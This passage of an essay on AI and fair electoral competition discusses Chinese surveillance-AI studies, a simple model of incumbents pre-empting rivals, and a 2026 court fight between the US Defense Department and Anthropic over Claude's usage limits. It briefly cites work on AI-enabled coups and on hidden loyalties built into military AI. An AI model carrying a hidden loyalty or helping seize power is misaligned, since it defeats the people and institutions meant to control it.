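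American courts forced the immigration agency to defend its decisions, and in October 1932 a German court restored part of what Papen had taken from Prussia. Rozenshtein therefore goes too far in claiming that the real constraint on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli 2026, a response to the lecture). Still, the American government and Papen's each had months in which only their own officials could have stopped them.

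Those officials often cooperate, so it is uncertain how much protection would disappear with them. The analysts in the visa case, for example, worked through the list they were given. Replacing willing officials changes little except the cost. The loss is greatest when an order is so plainly unfair that many people would have balked at it, which is when a rival most needs them to. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI, because no people are left in a position to control it.

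### What researchers have measured

Most of the evidence on AI and political control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local authorities buy facial-recognition systems in response to unrest, and whether the systems then reduce it. They matched news data on protests with government purchasing records. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million contracts.

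After an episode of unrest, the local police bought more facial-recognition AI, and the increase was largest in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which suggests they meant to use the software rather than just impress their superiors.

The second question is harder to answer. The police buy these systems where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the systems look useless or even harmful. Beraja and his colleagues therefore used weather conditions that make people more likely to protest, since the police can't control the weather. In places that had already built up more police AI, the same weather led to less unrest. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect, so general prosperity or an interest in technology is an unlikely explanation.

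Police forces that bought more of this AI later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the jobs they filled were skilled desk jobs. This is the best available sign that AI can replace some of the people enforcement depends on, although the remaining officers could still have refused an order.

The second result is that the companies produced about 49 per cent more software products, including products for ordinary customers, within two years of their first contract from a police force in a place with recent unrest. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Schmitt's comparison with surplus value lacked this kind of mechanism, in which the government's purchases improve technology that then strengthens the government.

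Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They measured protests, and their study cannot be used to estimate how much AI would reduce an opposition party's chance of winning an election, because China has no contested national elections. The AI systems they studied were also much less capable than today's. A democracy with free courts and newspapers might see a smaller effect, or a backlash.

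*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, particularly in years of domestic unrest. This suggests that elected governments are among the buyers. The imports tended to coincide with a decline in the quality of the countries' institutions. That correlation doesn't show that the imports caused the decline, since a government that is already attacking its courts may also want more cameras.

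### The pre-emption model with AI

In the first case of the pre-emption model, the incumbent closed its rival's chance if *q*, the risk that the rival would do the same, was above 0.25. The cost of closing, *c*, was 2. If software can replace some of the people who might strike in protest, *c* falls. With *c* = 1.5, the incumbent acts if

1.5 < 1 + 4*q*

so the threshold is 0.125, half what it was.

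AI could also make defeat more frightening. A rival who controlled the same systems might be much harder to remove, which would raise *D*, the loss from being shut out for good. If *D* rises from 10 to 18, the right-hand side becomes 1 + 8*q* and the threshold drops to about 0.06.

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how AI affects any of them, but they show how little suspicion might be enough to make a party act. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent suspicion of the rival was not enough to make either party act, but it is enough when the threshold is 12.5 per cent.

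AI could also make an attempt to close the chance more likely to succeed. If it raised the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent, with *c* still at 2 and *D* at 10, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to about 0.38. A higher success rate could therefore matter as much as a lower cost.

But AI might also help an incumbent win open elections, through better publicity or the selective use of vague laws, and a government that expects to win has less to fear from holding them. The last row of the table shows the case where the incumbent's chance of losing, *p*, falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

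| Assumptions | The incumbent closes the chance if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| First case (*p* = 0.5, *D* = 10, *c* = 2) | 0.25 |
| Closing costs less (*c* = 1.5) | 0.125 |
| Closing costs less and being shut out is worse (*D* = 18) | 0.06 |
| Both, and the incumbent is less likely to lose (*p* = 0.25) | 0.25 |

In the last row, the three changes cancel out, so the incumbent is no more likely to end elections than it was without AI. But the challenger's chance of winning at least one of the next four elections has still fallen from 94 to 68 per cent, even though all four may be legal.

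## Whether the government in office would be the one to gain

The AI figures in the pre-emption model are based on the assumption that the incumbent controls the systems. But private companies build most advanced AI, and governments buy access to it. A company can refuse some uses, and an opposition party may be able to buy or download a system that is nearly as good. AI's effect on the equal chance therefore depends on who ends up controlling the systems.

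| Who controls advanced AI | What the incumbent gains | What a challenger's chance depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Every use that its own lawyers consider lawful | Courts that can say no, and a government that leaves office when it loses |
| The companies that build it | Whatever at least one capable company will supply | Companies treating all parties alike |
| Nobody, because it has spread widely | A head start, plus the powers only a government has | The length of the head start and the speed of the courts |

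In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought the AI company Anthropic over which of the first two arrangements should apply to the armed forces.

### The dispute over Claude

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

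On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply that day. The government issued its written reasons, a four-page memorandum, the next Monday.

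Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do to a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, malicious changes, taking data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
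| Interim ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | For the government, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted the government's argument that it could not rely on a supplier that might build its own policy into a weapon system. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training Claude to refuse tasks, so a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He also held that the department had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

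Anthropic argued, and Lin agreed, that the government was punishing the company for speaking out, had given it no chance to respond, and had stretched a law against saboteurs. The company could not access, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and the government had dropped its claim that a back door existed. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the under secretary who had written the memorandum emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Officials later discussed how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

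Lin's account of the motive is convincing, because people who fear sabotage do not usually hurry to sign another contract with the company they suspect. But Katsas's argument does not depend on the motive. A company that trains a model can train it to refuse, and a military planner has reason to care about that even if the company is open about it. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the law before it did not require a bad motive.

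On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### Was "supply chain risk" an indeterminate concept?

Under § 4713, the government in office was the one to gain. The majority read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a company that openly trains its product to refuse a task is manipulating it. Most people would take the word to mean something underhand, especially in a list that begins with sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not believe Congress had meant the majority's reading, and warned that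 a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being legally classed as a national security threat.

Past practice offered little guidance, because Endrias and Rozenshtein, writing in the legal site Lawfare in 2026, found only one publicly reported use of these powers before Hegseth's. Schmitt thought the premium was hard to calculate in abnormal times. It is also hard to calculate when a power is new, because nobody knows how far officials will stretch it.

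Lin rejected the government's reading of § 3252. She had a clear basis in the word "adversary", and wrote that a supplier does not become one by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. Her reasoning supports Schmitt's critics, who argue that precise drafting limits what a government can do.

But the government could use both laws at once. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, the government "only had to win once". If each law had given it a 50 per cent chance in court, its chance of winning at least one case would have been 75 per cent. A precise law therefore gives little protection if a vaguer one applies to many of the same cases.

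Anthropic is a supplier and does not stand for election, so the dispute bears on the equal chance only indirectly. Trump called the company "radical left", and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings against them. A company that depends on defence contracts might hesitate to sell its best system to the president's opponents.

### What interim relief changed

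Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but it did not require the department to use Claude. When the government later argued that Anthropic had kept its federal contracts and become more valuable, Lin answered that this was because of the injunction. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

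The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view on the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a suspension on 11 March, and the judges refused it four weeks later. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military supply during a war. They sped up the case, but the final ruling did not come until 25 September. Under the department's original timetable, its staff would have had 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to remove Claude from every system.

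The department kept using the product it had called a threat. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was supporting the bombing campaign in Iran.

The injunction came 27 days after the president's announcement. This was fast for American litigation, and the injunction saved a good deal of Anthropic's business. In the rally case, the minister issues her ban on day 5, so an injunction that took equally long would come on day 32, two days after the vote.

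### If the government commands the systems

The phrase "all lawful uses" limits the government less than it seems to, because the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful. Much like an indeterminate concept, it leaves the incumbent free to do whatever no court has yet forbidden, including things that no legislature considered because they were impractical. Amodei made this point about surveillance in the negotiations, arguing that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was never written to address.

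The department has a democratic argument for its position. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department also said it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose.

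That argument holds only as long as voters can remove the president. If a government controls AI that makes it harder to defeat, the elections that justify its control become a weaker check on it. The equal chance survives if the AI systems pass to whoever wins, as the advantages of office passed to Tisza in Hungary. But both sides then have more to gain or lose from an election, so each is more tempted to act against the other first.

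### If the companies decide

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised its concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. A company's limit binds a government only if every capable supplier keeps to it. If four suppliers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing a request, there is about a 6 per cent chance that all four will refuse.

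Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend in *AI-enabled coups* that governments buy military AI from several providers, so that no single company can build in a hidden loyalty. That seems sensible, but having several providers also makes it easier for a government to find one that will do what it asks.

Anthropic's control was also weaker than the public argument suggested. The two limits were promises in a contract. The company could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not technically enforce the limits on a model it had already delivered. The limits also covered little of what matters for the equal chance. For example, a minister could use Claude to draft 300 local rally bans without breaching either limit.

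Training gives a company firmer control, because a model that has learned to refuse will do so no matter who owns the computer it runs on. For this reason, some scholars want AI built to refuse unlawful orders. But after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an American company that sells such a model to the Department of Defense could count as a supply chain risk because of the refusals themselves, at least if the department considers the refused tasks necessary and authorised.

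Company control poses its own danger to the equal chance. A supplier could give one party its best model and tell another that it has no capacity to spare. Laws requiring equal treatment of parties would not normally apply, since the supplier is not part of the state. A company can favour one side or withhold help from a government, but it cannot ban a rally or arrest a candidate, so it needs the state to shut the other side out.

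The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does little to settle who should control these systems. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI four days after the appeals court ruled. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These promises cover how the companies run themselves, not what a government may do with the AI it buys. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he would name its overseer, who will therefore owe the post to the incumbent.

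### If the opposition can use AI too

Open models are AI systems that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. An opposition party could therefore run software close in capability to the government's without permission from a company or a ministry.

A four-month lag is much longer than the 30 days before the vote in the rally case. If the government gets a new capability on day 5, its rivals get the equivalent around day 125. Over a four-year term, the lag matters mainly in the last four months, because the opposition can match anything that appears in the first 44 before the election. But an incumbent can hold a new method back until those last months, just as the minister could wait until day 25 to issue her ban.

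How much a government gains from having a better model also depends on the task. Writing a court challenge to a rally ban takes a certain level of skill, and once open models reach it, a better model in the ministry makes little difference. Breaking into a computer network depends on being ahead of the defender, so a lag of months could be decisive.

Access is also least equal in cyber capability. OpenAI limits the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its strongest released model, to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. The restriction is reasonable, because anything the company gave to every political party would soon reach criminals too. But an opposition party may be unable to test its own defences against the strongest available attacker.

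There is some evidence that AI helps people whom a government is trying to silence. In December 2023 the former Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan was in prison, and his party complained that the authorities were preventing its rallies. It held one online instead, where an AI copy of Khan's voice delivered a speech based on notes he had given his lawyers. Candidates backed by the party won more seats than any other group in the February 2024 election, although its rivals formed the government. After Venezuela's disputed election that July, journalists who feared arrest used AI-generated presenters to read their news.

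Both examples concern getting a message out. They do not show that AI changed a result, and Khan's party was popular anyway. Software is much less help against a government's other advantages. It cannot give the opposition the police files, the tax records or the legal power to close a hall. With the 300 local bans, AI would let the party file 300 lawsuits on day 5, but the court could not hear them any faster.

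### Giving rivals and courts the same tools

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, and that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Giving courts and opposition parties the same capabilities and expertise would mainly reduce the government's advantage in interpreting vague terms. The minister in the earlier example picked a definition of danger that banned 88 opposition rallies and six of her own side's. With the same software and police reports, the opposition could show a judge that pattern within hours.

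The main objection is security, since every additional user is another way for a dangerous capability to leak. This objection is strong for cyberattack tools but weak for software that reads police reports and statutes.

It also matters who holds the contract, and legislatures and courts would be safer with contracts and budgets of their own. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government and answers to the president, to supply Claude to Congress and the courts as well as to the executive. On the day of Trump's announcement, the agency said it was suspending all Anthropic models on its AI platform for federal agencies.

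### Records that outsiders can audit

Australia's royal commission on the Robodebt scheme recommended in 2023 that the government let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that it consider giving a public body the power to audit them. These changes would weaken the presumption of legality, because people could challenge a system's output without having to guess how the system worked.

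Governments will object, with some reason, that auditors could expose secrets, especially in defence and policing, but a security-cleared auditor could see what the public cannot. The government version of Claude already assigns risk scores to the requests it receives and stores them, though Anthropic has no access to them. The department holds the record of its own conduct, and an audit would be of little use unless someone outside the department could read that record.

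The Anthropic case also suggests that auditors should check when officials wrote their reasons and what instructions they gave any software they used. Lin became suspicious partly because the file was so thin, and because officials had written the reasons one business day after Hegseth announced the result. A language model could have produced 400 pages in the same time. If reasons become that easy to write, a judge will learn nothing from their length and polish, and the dates and instructions will matter far more.

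### A delay before orders take effect

A mandatory pause would reduce the advantage of immediate enforcement. Lin came close to requiring one when she held that the government must tell a company the case against it and hear its answer before punishing it, unless there is a real emergency. German administrative law goes further in principle, because an objection normally suspends an official order unless the authority gives written reasons why the order must take effect at once.

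If the rally bans could not take effect for four days, the party would lose no time to a single ban issued on day 5, because the court would suspend it on day 9. With 300 local bans and ten hearings a day, the average loss would fall only from 17 days to 13. A fixed delay therefore gives poor protection against a large number of bans. A more effective rule would give a computer-drafted order against a competing party no force until a judge had looked at it, so that the minister would have to wait in the queue instead of the party.

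One objection is that some threats cannot wait, so every rule of this kind needs an exception for them. Hegseth used such an exception. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that he found an "urgent national security interest" requiring immediate action, and Anthropic complains that he skipped the steps Congress had laid down. "Urgent" is another indeterminate concept that the incumbent interprets first. If the exception lapsed after two days unless a court confirmed it, the government could still act in real emergencies but would gain much less from claiming false ones.

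### Faster courts

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for the simplest form of this remedy, either a suspension or an accelerated hearing. Courts could also use AI themselves to sort cases and identify those that raise the same question. Brazil's Supreme Court began developing a system called Victor in 2018 to classify incoming appeals. Faster sorting would help a good deal with the 300 bans, even if judges still decided each case.

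| Bans the court can suspend each day from day 9 | Average campaign days lost in each town |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17 |
| 20 | 11 |
| 30 | 8.5 |
| All 300 at once | 4 |

A judge who rules quickly has less evidence, and one who relies on software to group the cases may miss the one town where the danger was real. That risk seems acceptable for an interim order, which the judge can reverse the following week.

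How judges weigh the harm matters at least as much as how quickly they act. The D.C. Circuit had four weeks to consider Anthropic's request. It accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but refused the request because it saw the harm as mainly financial and the military's need as pressing. If an opposition party asked a court to let it hold rallies again, the judges would likewise weigh the harm to the party against a minister's warning of violence.
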